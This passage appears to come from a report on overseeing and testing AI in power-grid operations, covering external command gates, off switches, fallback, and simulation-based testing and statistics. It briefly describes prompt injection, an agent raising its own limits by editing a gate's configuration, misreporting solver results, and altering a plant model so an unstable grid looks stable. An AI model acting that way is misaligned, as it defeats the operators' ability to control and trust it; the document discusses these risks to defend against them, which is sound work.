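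A company can decide how closely to oversee a task by comparing the harm from a delay with the harm from an unchecked action. Restoring power after an outage can usually wait a few minutes, and a wrong step could energize a line under repair, so Sharma and Pursiainen want a person to approve the action first. They consider human supervision enough for predictive maintenance and steady operation. They accept full automation for balancing that has to happen within milliseconds, as long as the design itself keeps it safe.

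That last recommendation is compatible with the Highest rating that Jones and colleagues give to control at this speed. The AI should have the job only if conventional equipment makes a wrong action harmless.

Supervision works only if the supervisor can react before the system does damage. An operator who checks a screen every 20 minutes cannot supervise software that can overload a power line in two minutes. If the software may make only one small change every five minutes, the operator will find about four new changes at each check and can still reverse them, provided someone notices that they are wrong.

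Sharma and Pursiainen add an arrangement called human in command, in which people set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds and the AI works within them. They recommend it for crises, but any AI that acts without case-by-case approval needs a person to set its limits first. Whoever lists what the AI may do is approving those actions in advance, which deserves as much care as approving them on the spot.

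### Enforcing the limits outside the model

A policy that calls an AI advisory means little if the AI's account can operate breakers. CISA and its partners recommend that the control network push data out to the AI without giving it a persistent connection back in. They recommend one-way transfer for data that must cross into business networks. Their reason is mainly security, since an attacker who takes over the AI would then have no easy route to the equipment. This setup also keeps the AI advisory, because its output reaches the grid only if a person enters it.

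To control equipment, the AI needs a path for sending commands back, and the company should keep that path narrow. It could carry a single type of message, such as a requested value for one named setting, and end at a gate, a small conventional program between the AI and the equipment. The gate holds a fixed list of permitted actions and their limits, and rejects everything else. A list of forbidden actions would be weaker because it would omit any action its authors didn't foresee, and agents can combine actions into sequences that nobody wrote.

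Telling the model its limits does not replace the gate. A language model receives instructions as text in its input, and an attacker can plant other text that overrides them, which security engineers call prompt injection. A model that misjudges the state of the grid may also misjudge whether the rules allow its action. Engineers cannot test a neural network at every boundary, as they can a comparison between two numbers. Updating the model may also change its behavior but leaves the gate unchanged.

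The general principle from CNSC, ONR and NRC is to pair the AI with the simplest possible technology so that the AI's unknown failures cause no harm. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 ISO report that covers non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. They also cite the EU's AI Act, under which oversight of a high-risk system includes, where relevant, built-in constraints that the system cannot override. But if the gate needs so much logic that it could select the action itself, the company probably doesn't need the model.

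It is easy to build a gate that only appears independent. If the gate takes a setting's current value from the AI's message, a false value can let a large change pass as a small one. The gate has to read the equipment directly and keep its own clock. The AI's account must also not be able to edit the gate's configuration, because an agent that can change files could otherwise raise its own limits.

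Limits on size and rate apply to one setting, but the effects of an action spread across the grid. Before passing on a request, the gate can have the control room's software run a power-flow calculation with the change in place, then repeat it for the contingencies that the N-1 rule covers. The agents at Pacific Northwest already call a conventional solver, but an agent can give a solver the wrong case or misreport the answer, so this check has to run separately from the agent. It suits actions that can wait for the result. Errors in the grid model, such as showing an open breaker as closed, will also make the calculation wrong.

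#### Thresholds for stepping back

CISA and its partners want owners to set thresholds at which a process reverts to non-AI systems. The easiest thresholds to set are based on data quality, such as the age of a reading, a gap in the record or a disagreement between two instruments. The AI's confidence is harder to use, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer when an input is unlike its training data. A rule such as "act only above 95% confidence" needs evidence that actions rated at 95% are right about 95% of the time.

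The agencies point out that owners also need to compare false alarms with the number of real events. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 readings a day, of which 5 show a real fault. It finds all 5 but wrongly flags 1% of the healthy readings, so it raises about 105 alarms, of which about 100 are false. An operator might accept this detector if its alarms only prompted a second look, but if they tripped a breaker automatically, it would cut off healthy equipment about 100 times a day.

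#### Logs, the off switch and fallback

The agencies recommend logging the AI's actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. If the AI uses an operator's login, an investigator cannot tell whether the AI or the operator changed a setting. A separate account also lets staff stop the AI by revoking its access without locking out operators. The log should include requests the gate rejected, because a rise in rejections may be the first sign of model drift.

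An off switch should cut the AI's path to the equipment rather than send it a request to stop. This is harder when the AI is built into a device, as CISA and its partners say is now sometimes the case. They advise owners to specify when AI features can be disabled, keep that control themselves, and ask whether the product can run without constant access to the vendor's cloud.

Switching the AI off is safe only if manual or conventional operation can take over. The agencies want owners to include procedures for bypassing or replacing the AI in their existing safety and incident plans. Falling back is simplest when the AI only adjusts the target of a conventional controller, because the controller keeps working without it. If the AI has replaced the controller, the owner has to keep another controller ready, or staff who can do the job by hand.

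### An illustration: the voltage assistant

In a hypothetical example, a conventional regulator at a power plant holds the voltage at a nearby substation to a target, the set-point, which an operator changes a few times a day. The power company now lets an AI assistant adjust the set-point as solar output rises and falls.

The equipment tolerates 95% to 105% of its nominal voltage. The assistant may request only values from 98% to 102%, in steps of at most half a percentage point, and at most one step every five minutes. If $v$ is the present set-point, $v'$ the requested one and $\Delta t$ the number of minutes since the last change, the gate requires

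$$98 \le v' \le 102, \qquad |v' - v| \le 0.5, \qquad \Delta t \ge 5$$

It also requires readings less than 30 seconds old and a power-flow calculation that shows every voltage and line loading within limits after the change. If the data are stale or the calculation fails, the assistant switches to advisory mode. It can still display a suggestion, but the regulator holds the last set-point and an alarm alerts the operator. Only the operator can restore active control, because an unreliable data link would otherwise switch the assistant on and off repeatedly.

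It is better for the fallback to hold the last set-point and let the operator decide than to return to a standard 100%. If the set-point stood at 102%, returning to 100% would be a change four times as large as any the AI may make.

| Limit | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One permitted action | A request to open a breaker or alter a relay | Harmful changes to the set-point itself |
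| Band of 98–102% | A request for 120% after a software error or an attack | A value inside the band that is wrong for current conditions |
| Half-point steps | A jump from 98% to 102% | The same move in eight steps |
| Five-minute interval | Rapid swings up and down | Slow swings, with up to 288 changes a day |
| Fresh data | Changes based on a frozen feed | Fresh readings from a faulty instrument |
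| Power-flow check | A step that would overload a line elsewhere | Errors in the grid model and events it does not simulate |
| Separate log | Nothing at the time | Any harm that occurs before someone reads it |
| Off switch | Further steps after someone uses it | Steps taken before anyone notices a problem |

Some of these gaps matter less because the limits overlap. If the voltage instrument reads 2 points low, the regulator will bring the reading to 102% while the real voltage is 104%, which the equipment can withstand. The AI's band should be narrower than the equipment's to leave room for such errors. If the instrument reads 4 points low, the real voltage would reach 106%. Neither the band nor the age check would catch this, but a comparison with neighbouring instruments probably would.

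Small steps that add up are more dangerous, because the screen can look normal throughout. To raise the voltage, the plant has to supply more reactive power, which engineers measure in megavars. Suppose the plant can supply 100 megavars, is supplying 30, and should keep 40 in reserve to hold the voltage up if a major line fails. Each half-point increase in the set-point takes another 8 megavars. The assistant raises the set-point from 98% to 102% in eight permitted steps over 35 minutes, which brings the plant's supply to 94 megavars. If the line then fails, the plant has only 6 megavars in reserve instead of 40, so the voltage sags, perhaps far enough to cut off customers.

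A power-flow check of the current grid would pass all eight steps, because nothing exceeds a limit until the line fails. A check that also simulates the loss of the line would reject the fourth step, which would reduce the reserve from 46 megavars to 38. The company could also prevent the assistant from moving the set-point more than one point from the value an operator last confirmed. The assistant could then take two steps up before waiting for a person, which would leave 54 megavars in reserve. But this cap does little if operators confirm the new value out of habit.

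A cap at one plant doesn't limit its neighbours either. If five plants use the same assistant, each can stay within its own limits while together they use up the region's reserve. A fault in the assistant may also affect all five. CNSC, ONR and NRC warn of common-cause failures when several reactors rely on the same AI, and the concern applies equally to voltage. The company would need a minimum reserve for the whole region and a single gate for requests from all five plants.

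The 40-megavar reserve is right for only one state of the grid. If one line is already out for maintenance, losing another might require 70 megavars, more than the 54 that the cap left in reserve. Engineers have to set the limits for the grid's weaker states, or have the gate recalculate them whenever a line goes out of service.

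## Testing in simulation before deployment

The voltage assistant could use up the plant's reserve in eight permitted steps, even though its limits looked sound. CISA and its partners want owners to look for such flaws first in low-fidelity tests, which are crude but quick to repeat. Owners would then use more realistic test systems, some with real hardware attached, before testing further in production. The agencies don't name every test in between or say how much testing is enough, but grid companies already have tools for most of the steps.

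### From old data to real hardware

The cheapest test is replay, in which engineers feed the AI past data that it did not see in training and compare its outputs with what happened. Most of the expense is the time engineers spend cleaning the data. A company can learn most of what it needs to know about a demand forecaster this way, because a forecast barely affects the demand it predicts. Replay is less useful for the voltage assistant. It shows how often the assistant would request a change and whether the gate would allow it, but not whether the change would have worked, because the recorded voltages result from set-points that operators chose.

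In a steady-state power-flow simulation, software applies each of the assistant's requests, recalculates the voltages and line loadings, and passes them to the assistant as its next readings. This test exposes the eight-step problem if the engineers also simulate the loss of a major line. The calculations are fast, so a company can run many thousands of them. However, they give only the state the grid settles into after a change, and a real grid may collapse before it settles.

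Dynamic simulation follows the seconds after a fault in steps of a few milliseconds. Suppose an AI recommends which plants to run tomorrow, and one of them fails. The frequency starts to fall at the rate

$$\left|\frac{df}{dt}\right| = \frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS}$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ is the lost power and $S$ is the total capacity of the spinning machines still running. $H$ is the number of seconds for which those machines could supply their full output from the energy stored in their rotation. On a 50-hertz grid with 30,000 megawatts of spinning machines and an $H$ of 4 seconds, the loss of 1,000 megawatts lowers the frequency by about 0.2 hertz a second. If the AI replaces half the spinning plants with solar panels, the rate doubles. With nothing to slow the fall, the frequency would reach 49 hertz, where automatic devices in Europe start to disconnect customers,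 in 2.4 seconds instead of 4.8. A power-flow calculation could show an acceptable result for both plans.

This stage costs more because it needs a model of every important plant's control equipment, and some of those models are confidential. It also takes far more computing time. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists stability tools separately from contingency analysis among the systems a control room relies on, so larger companies may already have the software.

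A digital twin replaces the fixed grid model with one updated from live data, so the AI has to cope with current maintenance outages, missing readings and breakers whose reported position contradicts the measured flow. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain et al., 2024) describes a twin at NREL that runs on a commercial energy management system. Its model of the western North American grid has 8,387 substations, and it can rerun years of recorded operation. Most of the cost comes from obtaining such a model and keeping it correct. A twin that only follows live data also misses conditions that don't happen to occur during testing, so testers have to add the rare ones themselves.

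None of these tests shows how operators will use the AI. A company can study that in a training simulator, which gives operators copies of their usual screens while an instructor triggers faults. The instructor can also insert a wrong recommendation and see who catches it. But operators know they are in an exercise, and a day in the simulator cannot reproduce the boredom that builds up over many quiet shifts.

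Simulator tests that include a human controller are slow because people work in real time. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes an air traffic simulation that runs about 50 times faster than real time for a single sector of airspace. At that speed, 1,000 hours of traffic take about 20 hours, but with a controller at the screen they take the full 1,000. The same simulation reproduces the course on which NATS, the British air traffic company, assesses its human trainees, so an AI can be tested on scenarios that a regulator has already certified for people.

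In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect real control devices to a simulated grid. For the voltage assistant, they would connect the plant's actual regulator and might find that it takes 0.98 where the assistant sends 98, or that it behaves oddly when a message arrives late. CISA and its partners suggest software copies of controllers as a faster option when physical effects don't matter. A hardware test needs spare devices, a simulator that runs as fast as they do and specialists to run both, and it can include only a few of the thousands of devices on a grid. NLR offers its ARIES platform for connecting an AI in a virtual environment to hardware.

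A tool that reviews maintenance requests can skip the hardware test because it doesn't control any device. It still needs replay, power-flow cases and a trial with the reviewers. The voltage assistant sends commands, so it should go through all six stages before shadow running. During shadow running, it receives live data but nobody acts on its outputs.

### Grid2Op and the competitions to run a power network

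RTE's open-source simulator Grid2Op provides a detailed example of a steady-state test. RTE ran its first *Learning to Run a Power Network* competition on an older platform in 2019 and built the later ones around Grid2Op. The competitors are also called agents, but most are not language models and learn instead by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward.

Each step in Grid2Op represents five minutes. The agent receives the complete state of the grid, including the flow on every line, production and consumption at every node, and which lines are out of service. It then picks an action or does nothing, and the simulator runs a power-flow calculation to produce the next state. The agent can try an action in simulation before committing to it, as human operators do, but it has no access to future demand or faults.

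*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) sorts an agent's actions into four types: switching a line, changing what plants produce, using batteries where there are any, and splitting a substation. Substations in Grid2Op normally have two busbars, the heavy conductors that lines, plants and customers connect to. Moving some connections from one busbar to the other turns one node of the grid into two, which changes the routes the power can take. Splitting a substation costs almost nothing, whereas a company has to pay a plant to change its output.

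By default, the agent can change only one substation and one line per step, and must wait before changing the same one again. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects automatically. The episode ends early if any customer or plant loses its connection to the grid. The simulator controls voltage and balances generation with consumption, so the agent does only part of an operator's job, and a company could not use the competition version to test the voltage assistant.

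#### What the scores measured

In *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) describe the 2020 competition, which had more than 300 participants and was the largest test of this kind for which they published full details. In one of its two tracks, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the other, the agents faced unfamiliar mixes of renewable and conventional power on a larger grid with more than 70,000 possible switching actions.

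The organizers tested each agent on 24 hidden weeks, each 2,016 steps long. An immediate blackout scored −100, surviving as long as an agent that did nothing scored 0, and completing the week scored 80. Agents could earn up to 20 more points by cutting operating costs. The final score was the average over all the weeks, so an agent could rank above another that had fewer blackouts. For example, without any points for cutting costs, an agent that completed 18 weeks and blacked out immediately in the other 6 would score 35. An agent that completed 12 weeks and blacked out when the do-nothing agent would have in the other 12 would score 40, despite having twice as many blackouts.

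A team from Baidu, the Chinese technology company, won both tracks with 59.26 and 51.06 points, although its members had no background in power systems. Marot and colleagues call some of the agent's moves seemingly super-human. Yet in the track with the opponent, there were 9 weeks out of 24 that no agent completed, most of them in winter, when demand is high. In the other track, there were 7 such weeks among those with the larger shares of renewable power. No team earned any of the points for lower costs.

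Simple rules did surprisingly well. The runner-up in the renewables track scored 49.32 by simulating actions from a fixed list of 200 and choosing among them. In the 2022 competition, according to van der Sar and colleagues, systems that used no learning took second and third place. Beating an agent that does nothing proves very little, so a company that tests an AI should compare it with a conventional program that searches a list of sensible actions.

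The 2021 competition dealt with oversight more directly. An agent could raise an alarm when it expected to fail, and it scored points if a blackout followed within a suitable time, with more points for naming the correct area out of three. Each agent had a limited budget of alarms, so it could not protect its score by raising them constantly. Any AI that acts alone needs to be able to warn its operator when it expects to fail, and the warning is useful only if someone still has time to respond.

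#### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) describes an agent for the small grid used in the 2019 competition, which has 14 substations and 20 lines. The agent survives an average of 98.43% of the steps in four-week episodes, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing. It acts when a line reaches about 98% of its limit. In training, it explores a tree of possible actions with up to 250 simulations, and a neural network learns from the branches that survive longest.

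Zetto and colleagues' agent did best with a reward of 1 for each step survived and 0 for a failure. With a reward that combined several goals, average survival fell from 7,937 to 4,484 steps out of 8,064. Giving the agent voltages and other readings besides line loadings slowed its training without improving its performance. They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough and suggest that much of the skill may come from the search and the physics calculations.

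Serious failures can still occur with an average survival of 98.43%. If 3 of 100 four-week episodes ended in a blackout halfway through and the rest ran to the end, the average would be 98.5%. A grid company would care about those three blackouts and whether they had a common cause.

Other recent tests are harder to compare. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) adds a safety filter that runs alongside the agent, much like the gate around the voltage assistant. Its tests include a grid with 59 lines, but each episode stops after 200 steps, or less than 17 hours. To make tests easier to compare, *RL2Grid* (2025) provides standard tasks and rewards built on Grid2Op. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini and colleagues, 2026) divides control among several agents, each of which may see only part of the grid. This arrangement resembles neighbouring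 control rooms more closely than a single agent with a complete view does, and current methods struggle with it.

### Power, rail and air traffic in one project

AI4REALNET, a European research project with a budget of about €4 million, runs from October 2023 to March 2027. It uses the same approach in three industries, with Grid2Op for power, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues explain in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* that operators in all three have limited capacity, a huge number of possible actions and little time.

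After a railway breakdown, a dispatcher can change a train's speed, route or platform, but a change that helps one train may delay others for hours. In air traffic, supervisors decide when to split a region of airspace into smaller sectors so that no controller has too many aircraft. Each split needs another controller, so an AI has to consider staffing as well as traffic.

According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's evaluation plan has 12 scenarios and 62 indicators, some of which measure operators' workload and trust. The researchers also built "perturbation agents", programs that imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures, and they measure how well the system recovers. So far, an agent that learned by imitation has outperformed the reinforcement-learning agents they compared it with.

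*AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) presents the project's open-source assistant for grid operators. One part is meant to predict when an agent is about to fail, which continues the idea behind the 2021 alarms. Bessa planned to bring the components together on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026. The project also planned three public competitions for that year, and *Flatland-rl* (Egli, 2026) announced one on train rescheduling in May. Grid companies could borrow much of this, but 62 indicators are too many for deciding whether to release a tool, so someone has to choose the few that would stop a release.

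### Choosing the scenarios

The test should include ordinary days, because the AI will spend most of its time in them. These should cover every season, weekends, holidays and planned maintenance. On many of these days the AI should do nothing, since needless changes wear out equipment and frustrate operators.

The next group of scenarios comes from the N-1 rule. Testing each outage on its own is practical even on a large grid. NLR says eGridGPT can run 1,000 outage scenarios in 30 minutes. At that rate, testing the loss of each of the 11,006 lines in NREL's western model would take about five and a half hours. Testing every pair would take almost three and a half years, because there are more than 60 million pairs. Engineers therefore have to select combinations of outages that could plausibly share a cause, such as the loss of two lines on the same towers, everything in one substation, or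 all the lines in the path of a fire.

Simulations should include separate test cases for bad data. *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (2025) tests how well models identify and locate short circuits when sensors fail, sampling slows or communications are lost. A missing reading is usually easy to detect, but an instrument that reads 4 points low is more dangerous for the voltage assistant because its readings look normal. Testers should also combine bad data with outages, since a storm can bring down a line and the communication link beside it.

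Simulations of extreme weather may be too mild if they rely on past records and planning figures. In February 2021, record cold pushed demand in Texas to 69 gigawatts, compared with a typical winter peak of 57 and an extreme winter peak that NLR puts at 67. A test that stopped at 67 gigawatts would have missed both the actual demand and the strain on operators. Choi and colleagues estimate that an emergency like this can produce more than 100,000 alarms a day instead of the usual 1,000, so a company that buys an alarm assistant should test it at a hundred times the normal volume.

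The 2020 competition supports testing somewhat beyond the expected range of conditions. The agents trained on grids with 10% to 30% renewable power, and the weeks that none of them completed had about 27% or 32%, so performance was already poor near the top of the training range.

Operators should write some of the test cases themselves, because they remember near misses and know which lines behave differently from the model. They can also include requests the AI should refuse, such as restoring a line before anyone has confirmed that the repair crew has left. The supplier should not see all of these cases in advance. One team in the 2020 competition did well on the practice weeks but lost 10 points on the hidden ones because it had tuned its agent too closely to the practice weeks.

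### Setting the pass criteria beforehand

The company should write down the pass criteria before the test, because a team that sets them after seeing the results can dismiss each failure as unrealistic. It should also name someone outside the project who can approve an exception. The company has to write most of the criteria itself. *Test And Validation Framework For Grid Data Analytics* (2026) still describes an agreed, uniform test framework as something the industry needs, and the European project designing one began only in June 2025.

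For the voltage assistant, a company might choose the following criteria. The numbers are illustrations.

| What the team measures | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Requests outside the limits that pass the gate | None in any scenario |
| Reactive power left for the loss of a major line | At least 40 megavars, or more when the grid is weaker |
| New voltage or line violations after a single outage | None that operators would have avoided |
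| Response to stale or contradictory readings | Advisory mode and an alarm within a minute, every time |
| Voltage control on ordinary days | At least as close to target as operators achieved |
| Harmful changes planted in the training simulator | Operators stop at least 9 out of 10 in time |

The team should apply these requirements to each group of scenarios separately. Otherwise, good results on 5,000 easy days could outweigh failures in all 20 winter storms. Even zero failures in 20 storms is weaker evidence than it looks, and a company needs statistics to work out how many cases it must test for a clean result to mean much.

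Speed requirements should come from the grid. Mussi and colleagues use the "last time to decide", which is the deadline for an action to take effect minus the time the action needs:

$$t_{\text{decide}} = t_{\text{deadline}} - t_{\text{lead}}$$

If an overloaded line will disconnect in 20 minutes and a power plant needs 12 minutes to change its output, the operator has 8 minutes to decide. An operator who needs 5 minutes to check a recommendation must receive it within 3 minutes. An assistant that answers in 2 minutes on average but takes 6 during a storm would fail this test.

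Tests should also cover operators' own requirements. Cassiadoro and colleagues, drawing on decades of control room experience, say that a new tool must be accurate, give a clear message, be available around the clock and let people take manual control when it malfunctions. A test should therefore include switching the AI off during a difficult case. After any fix or model update, the team should rerun the old scenarios and add new hidden ones, because a fix for one storm can make the AI worse at handling another.

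### Simulating each recommendation before an operator sees it

Tests before release cannot include the exact state the grid will be in when the AI makes a recommendation, so the company can also simulate each recommendation at that time. NREL designed eGridGPT to work this way. A language model interprets the operator's question, and other software calls the control room's analysis tools. The system then tests the proposed remedy on a digital twin of the grid before the operator receives it.

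The two kinds of testing catch different errors. Suppose the AI makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 would overload a line, and the simulation catches 9 of the 10. The operator then receives 91 recommendations, only one of which would overload a line. This is a large improvement, but in the 9 blocked cases the operator gets no help, perhaps during an emergency. Only the test before release shows how often that happens and in which conditions. It can also show whether the AI overlooks better remedies, which the simulation can't do because it checks only the remedy the AI proposes.

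This check, like the gate's power-flow check, should not depend on the language model. Choi and colleagues describe software that writes its own Python code to fetch files and start a simulation, but the final check needs fixed code, written and tested in advance.

An example in NLR's slides keeps the operator involved through yes-or-no questions. The assistant asks whether to restart a failed data link, whether to rerun the power-flow calculation and whether to change the output of power plants. Rerunning the calculation is harmless, but changing the plants' output affects the real grid. An operator who has just typed "yes" twice may do so again, so the last question should look different and show the simulation results.

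#### Agents that run grid studies

In newer projects, AI agents run whole studies for engineers. Picault and Goubet (2026) describe one such project at RTE in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*. They give a language model 33 tools that load a grid, change it, run calculations and draw diagrams, instead of letting it write arbitrary code. One agent drafts a plan, the engineer approves it, and other agents carry it out. Another tool exports the study as a script, so that someone else can rerun it without the AI.

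In early tests, an agent completed a multi-step N-1 analysis on standard test grids and on RTE grids of realistic size. Picault and Goubet don't yet give a success rate. They plan to test the tools without AI first, then the agents' use of them, and finally the system with RTE's staff. This order makes faults easier to trace. For example, the software removes some less important limit violations so that the results fit in the language model's input. If it removes the wrong ones, the summary will be misleading even if the agent makes no mistakes.

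Public benchmarks for such agents appeared in June 2026. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026) covers dynamic studies, and *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) covers steady-state ones. Each task in the dynamic benchmark includes a file that lists the parameters the agent may change, the files it must not change, and its limits on simulations and time. The agent doesn't see the reference answer. Without the limits on what it may change, an agent could make an unstable grid look stable by altering the model of a power plant.

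Researchers have since applied agents to more consequential studies. *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (2026) uses them to assess whether new equipment can safely connect to the grid, a use that Jones and colleagues place in their High tier.

An AI agent can misinterpret even a simple request without producing an error message. Picault and Goubet give the example of a request for an N-1 analysis of the effect of disconnecting line 171 on a standard test grid. An agent could simulate the loss of that line alone, or it could take the line out first and then simulate the loss of each remaining component in turn, which is what an engineer needs before a week of maintenance. Both studies would run correctly and produce a tidy report, so the test needs a reference answer from an engineer who knows why the analysis was requested.

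## What a passed simulation does and does not prove

Suppose the voltage assistant gets through 20 simulated winter storms without a failure. An assistant that fails in one storm out of ten would still have about a 12% chance of passing all 20. The clean result therefore rules out only failure rates high enough to make 20 straight passes unlikely.

Statisticians usually set "unlikely" at 5%. If $p$ is the chance of failure in one trial, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

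$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For 20 storms the limit is about 15%, or roughly one storm in seven.

With 3,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate falls to 1 in 1,000. An AI that decides every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, so about 105 failures a year remain possible. To lower that limit to one failure a year, a company needs about 315,000 clean runs. The true rate may be far lower than the limit, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

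The same formula gives the chance that an unsafe system passes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from language models. It reports that a model that fails once in 1,000 tries has a 73.1% chance of passing all 313 tests in a set.

Computing time is often a smaller obstacle than finding 315,000 trials that are independent and resemble the real grid. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a 118-node grid at nearly 54,000 steps a second on one graphics card, so 315,000 decisions would take about six seconds. The simulator is this fast partly because its simplified physics leaves out voltage differences, so it could not test the voltage assistant.

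### Runs that repeat each other

At one decision every five minutes, 3,000 decisions cover only ten and a half days. During a cold spell the grid hardly changes from one decision to the next, so an assistant that performs well at 6:00 will probably perform well at 6:05. If only separate days count as independent, ten days without a failure are compatible with a failure on as many as 26% of days.

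Engineers who test car sensors face the same choice. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) counts either a single frame or a whole recorded sequence as one unit, depending on which the test treats as independent. Because the 3/n limit depends on the number of units, counting every frame of a drive as a separate trial can make a short test look like a long one.

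Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026), in *FLARE*, avoided this mistake when they tested language models on restoring power after faults in local grids. They simulated 800 cases and gave each model five versions of the reports on each case, some with missing or wrong information. That made 4,000 runs per model, but they kept the five versions of a case together when they calculated the uncertainty. Treating the runs as 4,000 independent clean ones would put the limit at about 1 in 1,300, while 800 would put it at 1 in 267.

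Reusing scenarios causes a similar problem, because passing cases that the team has already fixed the AI to handle reveals little about its failure rate. If one of 3,000 new cases fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n (1 in 1,000) to about 4.7/n (1.6 in 1,000).

### Sampling rare events on purpose

Random sampling tests mostly easy conditions. If storms account for 1% of the year, 3,000 random decisions include only about 30 in storms, and 30 clean results still allow a storm failure rate of up to 10%. If the company instead simulates 3,000 storm decisions and all of them succeed, the upper limit on the storm failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If the assistant fails only in storms, the limit for the whole year is 1 in 100,000, or about one failure a year. Random sampling would need 300,000 clean runs to establish the same yearly limit.

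When some runs fail, the team has to correct for having tested too many storms. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes the correction, which weights each class of test cases by how often it should occur in real use:

$$\hat p = \sum_k w_k \frac{f_k}{n_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of real decisions that belong to class $k$, and $f_k$ is the number of failures in the $n_k$ runs of that class. Suppose the assistant fails 6 of 3,000 storm decisions and none of 1,000 ordinary ones. The raw failure rate, 6 in 4,000, would mean 158 failures a year. If storm decisions make up 1% of real decisions, the weighted rate is 1% of 0.2%, or 0.002%, which would mean about two failures a year.

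This estimate assumes that storms account for 1% of the year. If they account for 3%, it rises to about six failures. It also assumes that ordinary conditions are safe, but 1,000 clean runs alone are consistent with up to about 300 failures a year in those conditions. Engineers may have good reasons, such as large reserves, to believe that the assistant is safe on a mild day, but the storm tests don't show that it is.

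A condition beyond anything on the list, like the Texas demand of February 2021, gets no weight at all.

### Differences between the simulated and the real grid

The failure rates calculated so far apply to the simulated grid, and real equipment may behave differently from its model. Solar farms, batteries and many wind turbines connect through inverters, electronic devices whose response to a disturbance depends largely on their settings. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) cites multiple NERC reports on real disturbances, which found that some of these plants cut their output, pause or disconnect when voltage or frequency varies because their owners have not set them up to support the grid.

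This could cause the voltage assistant to pass in simulation but fail on the real grid. When the company simulates the loss of a major line, the model of a nearby solar farm keeps producing, and the reserve of 40 megavars is enough. If the real solar farm disconnects too, the plant has to support the voltage without it, and 40 megavars may be too little.

Data centres have also exposed mistakes in the models. According to NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), a set of papers from April, computing loads in Texas and on the eastern grid have disconnected unexpectedly many times since 2022, and planning studies did not predict these losses. In 2025, NERC asked grid companies about their methods and found that they generally lacked adequate procedures for such loads and relied on experience with older kinds of demand.

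The papers include a draft alert that advises planners to model data centres separately from other industry, and the computers separately from the cooling equipment. The models should include the voltage at which a site disconnects and the conditions under which it reconnects. For example, a model that treats a site as steady demand would not show it leaving the grid after 30 seconds at 85% of normal voltage. Under the draft, companies must report what they have done but face no penalty for ignoring the advice.

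People are also hard to model. In Subrahmanyam and Choudhary's simulation, sending a crew to inspect a line always takes 45 minutes. In a real storm, the crew might need three hours, or the dispatcher might send it to a hospital first. An AI that relies on inspections could therefore do well in the simulation but leave customers waiting in practice.

#### The 2026 standards for grid models

FERC approved five reliability standards in February 2026 that should make grid models more accurate. One requires planners to compare their model's power flows and its simulation of a local disturbance with the grid's actual behaviour at least once every 24 months. If a data centre connects just after one comparison, the next could be two years away.

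Another standard distinguishes verification, which compares a model with the documents on a plant's design and settings, from validation, which compares the model's results with measurements. A model can pass verification but fail validation if, for instance, a technician changed a setting without updating the documents.

The standard also requires owners of many inverter-based plants to supply electromagnetic transient (EMT) models, which follow the rapid changes in voltage and current that simpler models average out. It exempts older plants if the manufacturer no longer supports such a model. Six grid operators, including ERCOT, objected that planners cannot accurately assess grids with many inverters without these models. FERC kept the exemption because owners would otherwise have to build the models themselves through costly and risky tests. It said planners can use generic models instead.

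NERC wrote these standards for planning studies, but they also affect AI tests that use the same models. Before relying on a passed test, a company should find out when someone last compared the model with real events and which plants it represents generically.

### Learned controllers outside their training conditions

An AI can also fail on a perfectly modelled grid if conditions differ from those in its training. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of training on a slightly wrong model. They used the layout of a real local grid in northern Germany, with invented future demand from heat pumps and electric cars. A classifier looked for violations of voltage or line limits, and a learned controller then reduced consumption or solar output to fix them.

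With correct data on the lines, the system removed 98.9% of the total violation. Hoppe and colleagues then trained it on a model in which each line's electrical properties had random errors, typically around 5%, and tested it on the correct grid. It removed 79.6%, and the number of cases with a remaining violation rose from 60 to 301. The classifier missed 119 violations instead of 4. The system still did much better than no control, but a company that had tested it only on the wrong model would not have seen the decline.

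Random measurement noise made almost no difference to the total violation removed, but deliberate errors are more dangerous. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) describes how small changes to voltage readings, designed to mislead a learned controller, led to more voltage violations. The attack that lowered the controller's average score the most did not cause the most violations, so a test that reports only the score can underestimate the danger.

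#### Heavier loads and changed lines

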